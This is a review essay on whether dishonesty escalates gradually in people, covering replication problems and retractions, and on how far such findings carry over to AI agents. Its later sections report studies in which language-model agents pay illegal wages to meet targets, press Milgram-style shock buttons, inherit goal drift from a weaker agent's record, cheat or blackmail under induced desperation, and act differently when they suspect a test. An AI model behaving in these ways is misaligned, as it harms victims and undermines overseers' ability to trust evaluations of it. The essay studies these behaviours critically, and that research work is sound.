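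The penny-jar rows come from the 25 people in the scanner, each of whom played all three versions. Many cheated continuously in one block but not in another. If repeated lying had lastingly blunted their conscience, the effect should have carried over to the next block. Reeck and Ariely suggest that changing the payments acts as a reset. In their second experiment, they let people choose between the unequal payments and a flat 2.5 cents for any answer. The flat rate removed the temptation but paid less than even honest answers earned under the unequal payments. Five of the 15 continuous cheaters chose the flat rate, as did 68% of the fairly honest people. Those who chose it went back to unbiased answers, but because they selected themselves, this may reflect who they were more than the effect of the flat rate.

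The best evidence here that dishonesty grows over a longer session comes from a 2014 slot-machine study by Sharma and colleagues. Among people who kept losing, the share of continuous cheaters rose from 38% in the first of four rounds to 66% in the last, while among winners it rose from 19% to 26%. But the losers may have cheated more to recover their losses. Each lost $2.50 before every round, and someone who always gave the profitable answer would earn about $2.70 more than an honest player.

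### When dishonesty levels off

Dishonesty does not always grow steadily with repeated temptation. In 2015 Effron, Bryan and Murnighan gave people a short series of chances to cheat and found that cheating jumped at what participants thought was the last chance, rather than climbing steadily. They attributed the jump to a wish to avoid regretting a missed opportunity. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that the results differed from those of the penny-jar experiment because Effron's participants were paid for every round, while the penny-jar participants were paid for one round drawn at random.

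Wu and colleagues had 76 students roll a virtual die over 20 rounds and write down the first throw of each round, with more money for higher numbers. They told the students that the program stored only the last throw, but it also stored the first, so the researchers knew who had lied. Among the 38 students who would receive the money from one random round, lying became more common over the 20 rounds. Among the 38 who would receive the total from all rounds, it rose and then fell. The two groups lied about equally often overall.

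In two further experiments, which paid students for every round, dishonesty again grew over time among those dissatisfied with their pay but not among satisfied ones. Wu and colleagues explain this with moral balance theory, the idea that people allow themselves a certain amount of dishonesty and become more honest once they have used it up. If so, dishonesty would eventually stop growing on its own.

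There are two reasons to be cautious about the study. The researchers recruited only students who said they were taking part for the money. They also made their fitted curves start from no lying at an imaginary round zero, which builds an early rise into both curves. A separate analysis compared the rounds without this assumption and still found different patterns in the two groups, so the result doesn't depend on the curves alone.

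Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found a slight decline in lying. Their 40 participants shook a real die 90 times in a covered cup, where nobody could check the result, and expected to be paid the total. An honest group would report an average of 3.5. These participants reported 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so the excess shrank by more than a third, though the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Reis and colleagues had preregistered the experiment, but the comparison between halves was exploratory. They too suspected the payment rule, but when they varied it in another experiment, it made no difference to the amount of lying. That result is compatible with the one from Wu's team, whose groups also lied by similar amounts overall and differed only in how their lying changed over time.

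Taken with the penny jars, these studies suggest that self-serving lies can grow when each lie is a separate gamble on a single payment, but may well not grow when the money accumulates. In most real temptations, such as padding expenses or overbilling, the money accumulates.

### A gradual path or a sudden offer

Two teams have run gradual-versus-abrupt comparisons of dishonest behavior, and they came to opposite conclusions.

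*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies with several rounds each. Reeck and Ariely explain that the gains from cheating, or the chances to cheat, increased either gradually or all at once. In the final period everyone faced the same temptation, and participants for whom it had increased gradually cheated more than those for whom it had increased all at once.

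Reeck and Ariely reanalyzed one of the studies, in which 92 people did 50 rounds of a dots task. One group met tempting rounds more and more often as the task went on, and the other met them only in the last five rounds. In the gradual group, 26.1% became continuous cheaters, compared with 6.5% in the abrupt group (probably 12 people and 3 people). The true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 34 percentage points. Reeck and Ariely found the same pattern in another of the studies, with 207 people.

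In four bribery experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found that participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so directly than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it. A foot-in-the-door effect would predict the opposite. Köbis and colleagues kept the payoffs constant, so a larger payoff doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that people sometimes fall into corruption abruptly, over a "steep cliff", rather than gradually.

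### Do the two results conflict?

The two sets of findings conflict if the claim is that small steps always make people more willing to commit serious wrongdoing, since Köbis's four experiments are counterexamples. Both could still be right about the particular situations tested, because the experiments differ in what participants did, how the temptation developed and how easily participants could excuse themselves.

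In some of Welsh's studies the reward for cheating rose from round to round, so part of the increase in cheating may be a response to larger rewards. Comparing the gradual and abrupt groups in the final period avoids this problem, because both could gain the same amount then. But in the dots study, the gradual group had also had earlier chances to practice cheating, while the abrupt group had none until the last five rounds. Someone who had already given a false answer without consequences had a reason to do it again. A third group that faced the full temptation from the first round would show whether the gradual increase matters beyond the practice.

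The experiments also differ in timing and in how the dishonesty escalates. Each step in Welsh's dots task repeated the same act a few seconds later, and a wrong answer could pass for an honest mistake. In the bribery experiments, the severe act was different from the small ones, and participants could tell when they were moving to it. Repetition may plausibly wear down resistance to more of the same without making a recognisably worse act easier. Someone who has already bribed a little may also feel, in line with moral balance theory, that he has used up his allowance for dishonesty. These explanations are conjecture, since no experiment has compared both kinds of escalation in one design.

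The two teams also differ about rationalisation. Welsh and colleagues attribute their effect to moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of their own standards. Just before the last rounds of the dots task, they asked participants how much they agreed, for example, that choosing the side with fewer dots was fine as long as you tried. Participants in the gradual condition agreed more, and those who agreed more cheated more. The effect was weaker when a short exercise made people think about outcomes they wanted to avoid.

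The order of events is a problem for this explanation. Reeck and Ariely note that everyone they counted as a continuous cheater had begun an unbroken run of profitable answers before reaching those questions, so for many of them the excuses may have come after the cheating. Their estimate of how much of the effect occurs through moral disengagement also has a plausible range that barely excludes zero (0.02 to 1.22). In the bribery experiments, participants' evaluations of the acts couldn't account for the difference between the groups.

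Excuses might still help people continue once they have started. In two studies reported in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, participants read scenarios in which they had already behaved well or badly, then came up with justifications. Justifying bad behavior made further bad behavior more likely, especially among people for whom being moral was less central to their self-image. These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers had assigned the first misdeed, so participants had no misdeed of their own to excuse. A third study addressed this by using real behavior.

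### When someone else's standards slip

Many writers on the slippery slope also cite *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), but its experiments concern observers. Participants had to catch other people cheating. According to the paper, they were less likely to object when the other person's behavior got worse slowly than when it changed in one step. If true, this would matter for auditors and supervisors. It wouldn't show that small steps make anyone cheat more, and it is compatible with Köbis's finding that people who cheat tend to do so in one large step rather than gradually.

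The finding is now in serious doubt. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from, Bazerman wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results. In a message dated 25 February 2025, he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results. He had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

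Bazerman's message gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how far the replication fell short. But it carries more weight than a critic's doubts would, because he is one of the paper's two authors. He doesn't allege in it that anyone falsified the data, and a failed replication isn't evidence of that. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, discusses anomalies that the Data Colada bloggers identified in Gino's research. Those anomalies would count against the 2009 experiments only if they appeared in the data from those experiments.

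### Retractions and failed replications

The best-known case in this field concerns a paper on preventing dishonesty. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of at the bottom. All five later co-authored *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which found no such effect in five related experiments or in a large, preregistered direct replication of the original first experiment. FORRT now lists the 2012 paper as retracted. One of that paper's experiments used mileage reports from an insurance company's customers, which appear to be largely fabricated.

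Some of the retracted paper's authors also worked on the slippery-slope studies, though the paper itself contained no findings on growing dishonesty. Ariely is a co-author of the penny-jar experiments and of the 2025 work on continuous cheating. According to the penny-jar paper's contribution statement, he helped design the experiments, Garrett collected the data, and Garrett and Tali Sharot analysed them. Sharing an author with a retracted paper isn't evidence against a study, but the overlap is a good reason to want replications by researchers outside this small group, which produced much of the evidence.

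Another influential experiment by members of the group failed to replicate, without any question about its data. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on number puzzles than people who had recalled ten books they read at school. When both groups had the chance to cheat, the first claimed 1.45 fewer solved puzzles. In 2018, researchers published 25 direct replications with 5,786 participants, all following one preregistered protocol. In the main analysis, which covered 19 replications and 4,674 participants, people who recalled the commandments claimed about 0.11 more solved puzzles than the others, a difference compatible with zero and in the opposite direction from the original result.

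That experiment tested moral reminders, so it provides no direct evidence on whether lies grow. It did support a theory that some slippery-slope research relies on, that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. The replication removes one piece of evidence for the theory but doesn't challenge the observation behind it, that most people cheat much less than they could. Engelmann and Fehr put the usual level at about 20% of the possible maximum, even where there is little chance of being caught.

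### Which results have been checked?

The table shows the closest thing to an outside check on each of the main slippery-slope studies.

| Study | Claim | Closest later check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | Self-serving lies grow with repetition | Die-rolling experiments by Reis and colleagues and Wu and colleagues | Growth when one random round counted (Wu); a slight fall, or a rise and then a fall, when every round counted |
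| Welsh and colleagues | A gradual path produces more cheating than an abrupt one | Reanalysis by Reeck and Ariely | Same direction, but the same data |
| Köbis and colleagues | Severe bribery is likelier when the opportunity comes at once | Repeated across their own four experiments | Consistent, but all by one team |
| Gino and Bazerman | Observers overlook gradual erosion in others | Direct replication with Bazerman's participation | Did not confirm the original |

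None of these checks is an independent, preregistered, direct replication. The die-rolling experiments are conceptual replications of the penny-jar study, because they used a different task and had no partner who could lose money. The preregistration by Reis's team also didn't cover the change over time in the first experiment. Köbis's team made the data and materials from its bribery experiments public, which helps anyone who wants to repeat them.

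Repeating either of the gradual-versus-abrupt studies alone would show whether its result is reliable, but not why the two disagree. To find out why, one laboratory would have to run both kinds of escalation with the same payments. In one, participants would repeat the same small, deniable lie; in the other, they would move from a minor offence to an obviously serious one. Each would also need a group that faces the final temptation abruptly and a group that faces the full temptation from the beginning. With cheating rates as low as those in the dots study, where 3 of 46 people in the abrupt group cheated continuously, every group would need well over a hundred people to detect a difference half as large as the one Reeck and Ariely found.

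## How far do the human findings carry over to AI agents?

All the experiments described so far tested people, but writers now use the results to explain or predict what AI systems do. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins builds on Kaposi and Sumeghy's finding that participants who gave every shock neglected the rest of the memory test. She compares the experimenter's opening instructions to the earliest tokens in a language model's context. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the context is the text it can draw on at a given moment.) Whenever a participant skipped a step and the experimenter said nothing, the participant learned more about what the experimenter really wanted. By the end, the participant still had the instructions but was no longer guided by them. Robbins suggests that in a long session with an AI agent, recent text can likewise override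 the wishes the user stated at the start.

One figure she takes from the recordings fits this picture poorly. Obedient participants read the next question over the learner's protests in 28.7% of the sequences that contained protests, compared with 9.4% for those who later refused, and did so more often at every protest. The two groups apparently differed from the first protest, which suggests a difference between people at least as much as a gradual loss of the original instructions.

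*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI companies an idea that Vaughan developed in her study of the Challenger launch, that an organisation can come to treat each departure from its rules as the new standard. The paper acknowledges that its historical cases don't establish that this is happening at AI companies, and proposes checking whether successive versions of their public safety policies grow more permissive. That is a reasonable test of the people who run the companies, but it can't show that the agents they build will gradually lower their standards too.

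The prediction that AI agents will move from small wrong steps to serious ones usually rests on three premises. People who take small wrong steps go on to serious acts they would have refused at the outset, some psychological mechanism causes this, and AI agents share that mechanism. The human evidence for the first premise is mixed. Milgram never tested it, and the two teams that compared gradual with abrupt dishonesty got opposite results. Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism, as the dispute over the agentic state shows. Even if the first two premises held, the third would need evidence about the agents themselves. The prediction could also be true even if the argument fails, because agents might escalate for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

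### Agents under rising pressure

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) placed agents built on language models in simulated economies and raised their targets once every ten periods. In a simulation where agents set wages, the cost target in the final phase was 2,200 yuan, about 5% below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid the illegal wage, and the other three kept to the minimum. Agents in a matched group whose target never rose stayed within the law throughout. A second simulation, about trading, showed the same pattern. Violations appeared only once a lawful trade could no longer meet the target.

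Compliance collapsed within a single phase rather than eroding gradually. The paper attributes this to the schedule, because once a step put the target out of reach, it stayed out of reach for every decision in that phase. An agent drifting gradually into wrongdoing would probably have committed minor violations while it could still meet the target lawfully. These agents obeyed the law until it conflicted with the target, which looks more like a single choice between the two.

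However, the matched group's target never rose and never became impossible to meet lawfully, whereas the pressured group's did both. The study therefore shows that an impossible target produces violations, but not whether the earlier increases made agents more willing to commit them. A third group given the 2,200 target from the first period would have tested this. If five of the eight models had paid the illegal wage there too, the gradual increase would have had no effect.

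Some pressures that might be expected to sway people don't sway agents. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents built on large language models (LLMs) acted as auditors who had to estimate a figure while a message pushed them towards a different one. When the researchers added a hint about a promotion or a job to the message, the agents moved less than without it in all 12 settings, significantly so in ten. They also became more likely to name the hint as a threat and, in 11 settings, to refer the matter upwards, as auditing standards require.

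The agents nearly always mentioned the hint in their written explanations, so they had not overlooked it. But both hints also praised the agent, and a sentence of praise with no job offer also made agents yield less, so part of the resistance may have come from the praise. Either way, a temptation that would work on a junior auditor may not work on an agent.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) comes closest to comparing gradual with abrupt pressure. An agent answers a question, and a user then presses it to change its answer. In one arm, the user raises the pressure through three levels over three turns, and the conversation ends at the first concession. In the other arm, the agent faces only one of the three levels, in a single-turn conversation. Comparing the strongest push after two weaker ones with the same push on its own shows whether the build-up matters.

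Comparing agents under rising pressure with agents given a single strong push needs care, because the first group has three chances to give in. Suppose that, in single turns, 10% concede at the lowest level, 20% at the middle one and 30% at the highest. Even if earlier turns had no influence on later ones, 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about 50%, of the agents under rising pressure would concede at some point, compared with 30% of those given the single strong push. Counting only agents that reach the third turn would bias the comparison the other way, because the easily swayed ones have already conceded.

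The design also escalates the user's behavior. The agent may do nothing wrong before it concedes, so the experiment can't show whether committing a small violation makes an agent more likely to commit a larger one. In a second study in the same paper, agents are asked to change a customer's email address, which company policy allows only after valid verification. The study compares rising pressure with no pressure.

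### A language model at the shock machine

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) also repeated Milgram's experiment, with a language model as the teacher. They tested 11 models whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) are publicly available, and they used prewritten text for the experimenter's and the learner's lines. The panel had 12 buttons. The learner barely noticed the shocks at first, called them very painful after the seventh, asked to stop after the ninth, and gave no response after the eleventh.

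Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran eight versions of their experiment, with 30 runs for each model in each version, or 2,640 runs in all. The experimenter had five prods for the whole session, and a sixth refusal ended the session. Milgram's experimenter could start his four prods again whenever a participant resumed, so in this respect the models faced less pressure than Milgram's participants had.

In the version nearest to Milgram's, models pressed the last button in 65 of 330 runs, or 20%. That is well below the 65% in his baseline condition and the 43.6% that Haslam and colleagues calculated for people across 21 of his conditions. Three models produced 63 of the 65 completed runs: LFM2-24B finished 28 of its 30 runs, gpt-oss-20B finished 20 and Gemma 3n finished 15. The other eight models finished 2 of their 240 runs. An average across models therefore depends mostly on which models the researchers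 chose, much as the human average depends on which conditions Milgram tested.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the final shock. That describes a model's most compliant run out of 30 better than its typical run. In the version closest to Milgram's, the last button the 11 models pressed was, on average, about the seventh. After that button, the learner first calls the shocks very painful. Kimi K2.5 never reached the last button in any version.

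At least one model seems to have stopped because of what the learner said. The larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, stopped at button 8.97 on average, and the learner first asks to end the experiment after button 9. Individual runs may have varied widely, but this resembles the human refusals at 150 volts, where the learner's demand mattered more than the increase in voltage.

Models also seem to have been more likely to act on their objections when they could still read them. They could add comments after choosing whether to press, and in some versions the researchers deleted these comments from the context before the next turn, as developers sometimes do to save space. With the comments deleted, the number of runs that reached the last button rose from 65 to 105. DeepSeek-V3 went from none of its 30 runs to 18. However, Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran no tests of statistical significance,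 and several of the 11 models barely changed.

In other versions the program pressed every odd-numbered button for the model and recorded the press as the model's own. This raised the number of finished runs from 65 to 101 when comments stayed in the context. But the model now had only six decisions to make, and so fewer chances to refuse, which means the increase is not direct evidence that earlier presses lead to later ones.

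A technical fault also inflated compliance. Models had to begin each answer with a set word for pressing or refusing, and the program discarded answers it couldn't classify and asked again, up to ten times. Some models, especially the two from the gpt-oss family, tended to break the format when they refused, so a model could refuse, have its refusal discarded, and comply on the next attempt. Pihlakas and Dagohoy have not yet confirmed that most of the discarded answers were refusals. If they were, the procedure resembled the sessions in which Williams continued after a participant had refused the fourth prod.

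Pihlakas and Dagohoy conclude that models seem vulnerable to gradual violations of their values, but add that more experiments are needed. Every run started at the first button, so the study leaves open the same question as Milgram's. They propose a version that hides the model's past actions from it, and expect compliance to fall if those actions build momentum. This would test momentum well, provided the model still learned how the victim had reacted.

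A team at the University of Haifa found much higher compliance. In Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes 80 repetitions with models including two versions of ChatGPT, Kimi and Google's Gemini. The agents continued to 450 volts in 79% of cases. Afterwards they rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood the act was wrong and did it anyway.

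The ratings support only the first half of that conclusion, and only weakly. A model could rank the voltages correctly while treating the scene as fiction, so the ranking doesn't show that it believed it had hurt anyone. When a model objected that it was an AI system, the researchers also told it to imagine that it was human. A model playing a human in Milgram's laboratory has good reason to do what Milgram's participants famously did, so the result may instead reflect how well models know the original experiment.

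Pihlakas and Dagohoy recount that a 2023 test by Aher and colleagues reproduced the broad pattern of Milgram's results with a single GPT-3-era model, text-davinci-002. That model predates modern safety training, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

### Language models and failing investments

Staw's experiment is easier to adapt because it was already a written case with a written answer. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave it to OpenAI's o4-mini 2,000 times, 500 for each of Staw's four groups. The table shows how much of the $20 million, in millions of dollars, went to the division that had received the first investment.

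| Group | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the division, then got bad news | 13.07 | 4.65 |
| Inherited the choice, then got bad news | 9.43 | 5.18 |
| Chose the division, then got good news | 9.18 | 14.41 |
| Inherited the choice, then got good news | 8.35 | 14.19 |

After bad news, the model put less money into a division it had chosen than into one it had inherited, the reverse of what Staw found. The difference was only about half a million dollars, but with 500 runs in each group it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The news had a much larger effect, with the model giving about $9 million or $10 million more after good news than after bad. Participants in the 2025 human replication also gave more after good news, but by a much smaller margin.

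The prompts may have contributed to the reversal. Barkett and colleagues told the model responsible for the first choice that senior management was watching it closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. That threat of dismissal might encourage a model to abandon a losing division. Staw instead had his participants write their names on the case materials, which might encourage them to defend it.

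The same model appeared to escalate far more in two other experiments. In one, 99.2% of decisions counted as escalation when two copies deliberated as equals, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. But the published figures for this experiment are inconsistent. The average share given to the consumer division is 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which can't produce the overall average of 0.487 when the groups are nearly the same size. The gap may be real, but the data need checking before anyone relies on it.

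In the last experiment, the prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, but the useful comparison would have been the same executive without the attachment to the division. The model had made none of the earlier decisions. It continued a story about a man who would plausibly have stuck with his division, and readers might well have predicted the same ending.

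A simpler test of sunk costs found almost no effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B whether to continue a project, and varied whether the project had already received money. The earlier spending changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in each of 12 versions, compared with about 35 points in the human studies Bose used as a baseline. The prompts said that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which left little room for a mistake. But Bose also cites tests on eight models that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

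### Which mechanisms could agents share?

Of the explanations researchers have offered for human behavior, these results support dissonance least. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding a view of oneself that conflicts with what one has done. Staw's self-justification account uses it to explain why people responsible for a bad decision stick with it, but responsibility made o4-mini slightly readier to abandon a bad decision. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that models might have something functionally similar to dissonance, a tendency to continue whatever pattern their recent actions form. That is possible, but such a tendency requires no discomfort or self-image. Calling it dissonance would suggest that remedies for human self-justification should work on models, and there is little reason to expect that.

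Emotional adaptation is harder to assess. Garrett and colleagues proposed that lying feels less uncomfortable with practice. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so any change from one violation to the next has to come through the growing context. Models may still have something like an emotional signal. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite 2026 research by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found internal representations of emotion concepts in a model. Strengthening the one for desperation or weakening the one for calm affected whether the model cheated or resorted to blackmail. To show adaptation, such a signal would have to fade over successive violations, and larger violations would have to follow. The penny-jar design would suit that test well, and the signal would be easier to record than activity in the amygdala.

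Agents clearly defer to instructions, since developers train models to follow them. They also seem to respond to rank. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which models played principals and teachers, or managers and employees. Models in the junior roles were easier to persuade and complied more often when a superior asked for something unsafe. Deference could therefore produce high obedience rates in agents, as it may in people. But it doesn't predict gradual escalation, because an agent that does whatever its superior asks would press the last button immediately if told to.

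The study of rank also illustrates why it is hard to separate deference from imitation. Human writing is full of employees who give in to their managers, and a model cast as an employee may copy them. Agents could also learn to slide into wrongdoing by imitation. If people really do slide, models may learn the pattern from their emails, confessions and novels. But models also learn from textbooks that describe the classic experiments, including claims that later failed to replicate, so an agent could slide even if people don't.

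A language model can stay consistent with earlier text without human psychology, because it writes by predicting what should follow the text in its context. A record of small violations might therefore make another one a likely continuation. *Technical Report* (2025) measured how far agents drifted from their original goal over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more in settings that required them to adapt over a long time and put them under pressure to abandon the goal. The drift seemed to come partly from a growing tendency to match patterns as the context got longer.

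Newer agents do better, but they can pick up drift from weaker ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) asked agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to drift. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not correct themselves.

This is the best evidence here that earlier deviations encourage later ones, but it comes from a mechanism that people may not share. The word "slide" also needs care, because the recent agents resisted drifting when they started with a clean record and went wrong when they inherited someone else's deviations. A company that passes a task from a cheap model to a better one would therefore have reason to worry, even if the better model would never have strayed alone.

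Earlier text can also hold an agent back. In the version closest to Milgram's, where its own objections stayed in its context, DeepSeek-V3 never pressed the last button. If agents tend to stay consistent with earlier text, a recorded refusal should make another refusal more likely, just as a recorded violation should make another violation more likely. An agent that breaks a minor rule and then says it shouldn't have might either break more rules or stop.

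The table lists what each test compared, with the newest first.

| Study | What increased step by step | Comparison group | Does it show what the small steps add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* | The target | Agents whose target never rose | No |
| *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* | Nothing | Messages without the job or promotion hint | No |
| *Correction or Manipulation?* | The user's pressure | Agents that met one level of pressure in a single turn | Yes for pressure, but not for the agent's own violations |
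| Bose, sunk costs | Nothing | Projects without earlier spending | No |
| Pihlakas and Dagohoy | The shocks | None that started higher up the panel | No |
| *Inherited Goal Drift* | Nothing the agent did | Agents without a drifting record in their context | No, but it tests the effect of earlier text |
| Barkett and colleagues | Nothing; two decisions at most | Models that inherited the first decision | No |
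| *Technical Report* | Length of the task | Agents' undisturbed behavior | No |

### Models have read about the experiments

Burger and the Polish researchers turned away people who had heard of Milgram. Nobody can do this with a language model, because its training text almost certainly includes descriptions of his work. Bose tried to measure how much such knowledge matters by running classic experiments in two forms. The model got an ordinary task in the "blind" form, and in the "named" form Bose also told it which experiment it was taking part in. Bose also replaced the textbook materials with invented ones of the same structure, to see whether an effect still appeared with unfamiliar content.

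The clearest result concerned Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiment, in which a person judges the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third of people's answers go along with the group. In the blind form, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group in 120 trials. When the prompt named the experiment, it gave the group's wrong answer 83.3% of the time, and its explanations sometimes stated the correct length before it gave that answer. With invented materials, the rate in the named form was 39.2%. Two Llama models showed almost no conformity in either form.

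Another test shows how a memorised effect can be mistaken for a disposition. When the prompt named the experiment and described the participant as warm and cooperative, the larger Llama model conformed 46.2% of the time on the textbook task and 3.8% of the time on the invented one. A researcher who had used only the textbook task would have reported a human-like effect in that model.

Bose doesn't claim that the models recognised the experiment in any rich sense. Telling a model that it is in a conformity study might simply work as an instruction to conform. One could test this by giving the wrong name, such as calling the conformity task a study of anchoring, and seeing which effect appears. Also, only the conformity experiment used more than one model, so most of Bose's results come from a single model.

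The problem is probably worse for Milgram's experiment. An experimenter, a learner and a row of buttons that deliver stronger and stronger shocks are easy to recognise without a label. A model trained on accounts of the experiment could imitate the obedient majority or act on the moral that readers are supposed to draw from them, so either high or low obedience could come from memory. A better test would keep the structure but change the setting, for instance by having a manager give an agent a series of accounting instructions, each slightly worse than the last. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* comes close to this with its wage targets.

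### Models can recognise a test

A model may also suspect it is being tested without recognising the particular experiment, as some of Milgram's participants did. Participants who thought the shocks were fake obeyed more often than those who thought they were real. Bose summarises similar findings for reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering). These models refused more often when they took a request for an audit and complied more often when they took it for a hypothetical exercise. Models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the request as unreal.

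The two reactions bias an experiment's result in opposite directions. A model that treats a shock machine as make-believe may press every button because nobody gets hurt, and the study will overstate the danger. One that suspects a safety test may refuse because it expects to be evaluated, and the study will understate how likely it is to cause harm in ordinary work. A rate such as the 79% from Haifa or the 20% from Pihlakas and Dagohoy could include both kinds of run, and the overall figure doesn't show how many there were of each.

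Researchers can study suspicion in AI agents with better tools than Milgram's questionnaire. They can compare runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. As in Murata's analysis of the Milgram archive, though, the two groups may also differ in other ways. Researchers can also run an experiment that presents the same decision with and without signs that it is a test. This would show whether suspicion alters the behavior, but it could still miss suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

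### How much should the human evidence move a forecast?

A simple formula helps to show what a failed replication in people should do to a prediction about agents. Let H be the probability that the human effect is real, meaning that small steps do bring people to serious acts they would otherwise refuse. Let T be the probability that agents share its mechanism, and b the probability that agents show the effect if they don't share it. The probability P that agents show the effect is then:

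P = T × H + (1 − T) × b

Suppose a forecaster thinks agents probably work differently from people and sets T at 0.3, with b also at 0.3. If H is 0.8, P is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. If disappointing replications lower H to 0.5, P falls to 0.15 + 0.21 = 0.36. Another forecaster is nearly sure that agents share the mechanism, so she sets T at 0.9 and keeps b at 0.3. For her, the same replications lower P from 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 to 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.48. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured T, b or H.

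The change in P is always T times the change in H. Someone who doubts that agents resemble people should therefore gain little confidence about agents from a psychology experiment, and lose little if it fails to replicate. It would be inconsistent to cite Milgram's work as strong evidence about agents and then dismiss problems with it on the grounds that agents are different from people.

The formula assumes that T doesn't depend on whether the human effect is real, which may not hold if agents learn by imitating people. If people really do slide gradually into wrongdoing, human text contains more real examples of the pattern, so the chance that agents learned it rises with H. If agents learned the pattern only from textbook accounts, it belongs in b, and debunking the human effect wouldn't lower the estimate.

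The formula also gives agents no chance of sliding when T holds but the human effect is not real, although their consistency with earlier text could still make them slide. Allowing for this at the same rate b adds T × (1 − H) × b. The second forecaster's P then falls from about 0.80 to about 0.62, a drop of 19 points instead of 27, and the first forecaster's falls from about 0.47 to 0.41. The debate over the human findings should matter less for predicting agents' behavior if agents have more reasons of their own to slide.

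Direct tests on AI agents could soon outweigh all of this evidence. Ethics rules prevent researchers from having people go up to Milgram's strongest shocks, but a simulated victim can't be harmed, and a language model can start anywhere on the scale. One group of runs could press all 12 buttons in order. Another could be ordered to press only the last button, after reading how the victim reacted to the first 11 shocks from a different teacher. That account would give the second group the information a newcomer would otherwise lack. Repeating the test with several models and an invented workplace task would reduce the risk that the results reflect what the models learned about Milgram in training.

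If such a study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a clear effect would raise P from the first forecaster's 0.45 to about 0.93, and a null result would lower it to about 0.15. From a starting point of 0.36, P would move to about 0.90 or 0.11. The nine-point difference between assuming a sound human literature and a doubtful one would shrink to three or four points after one good experiment on agents.
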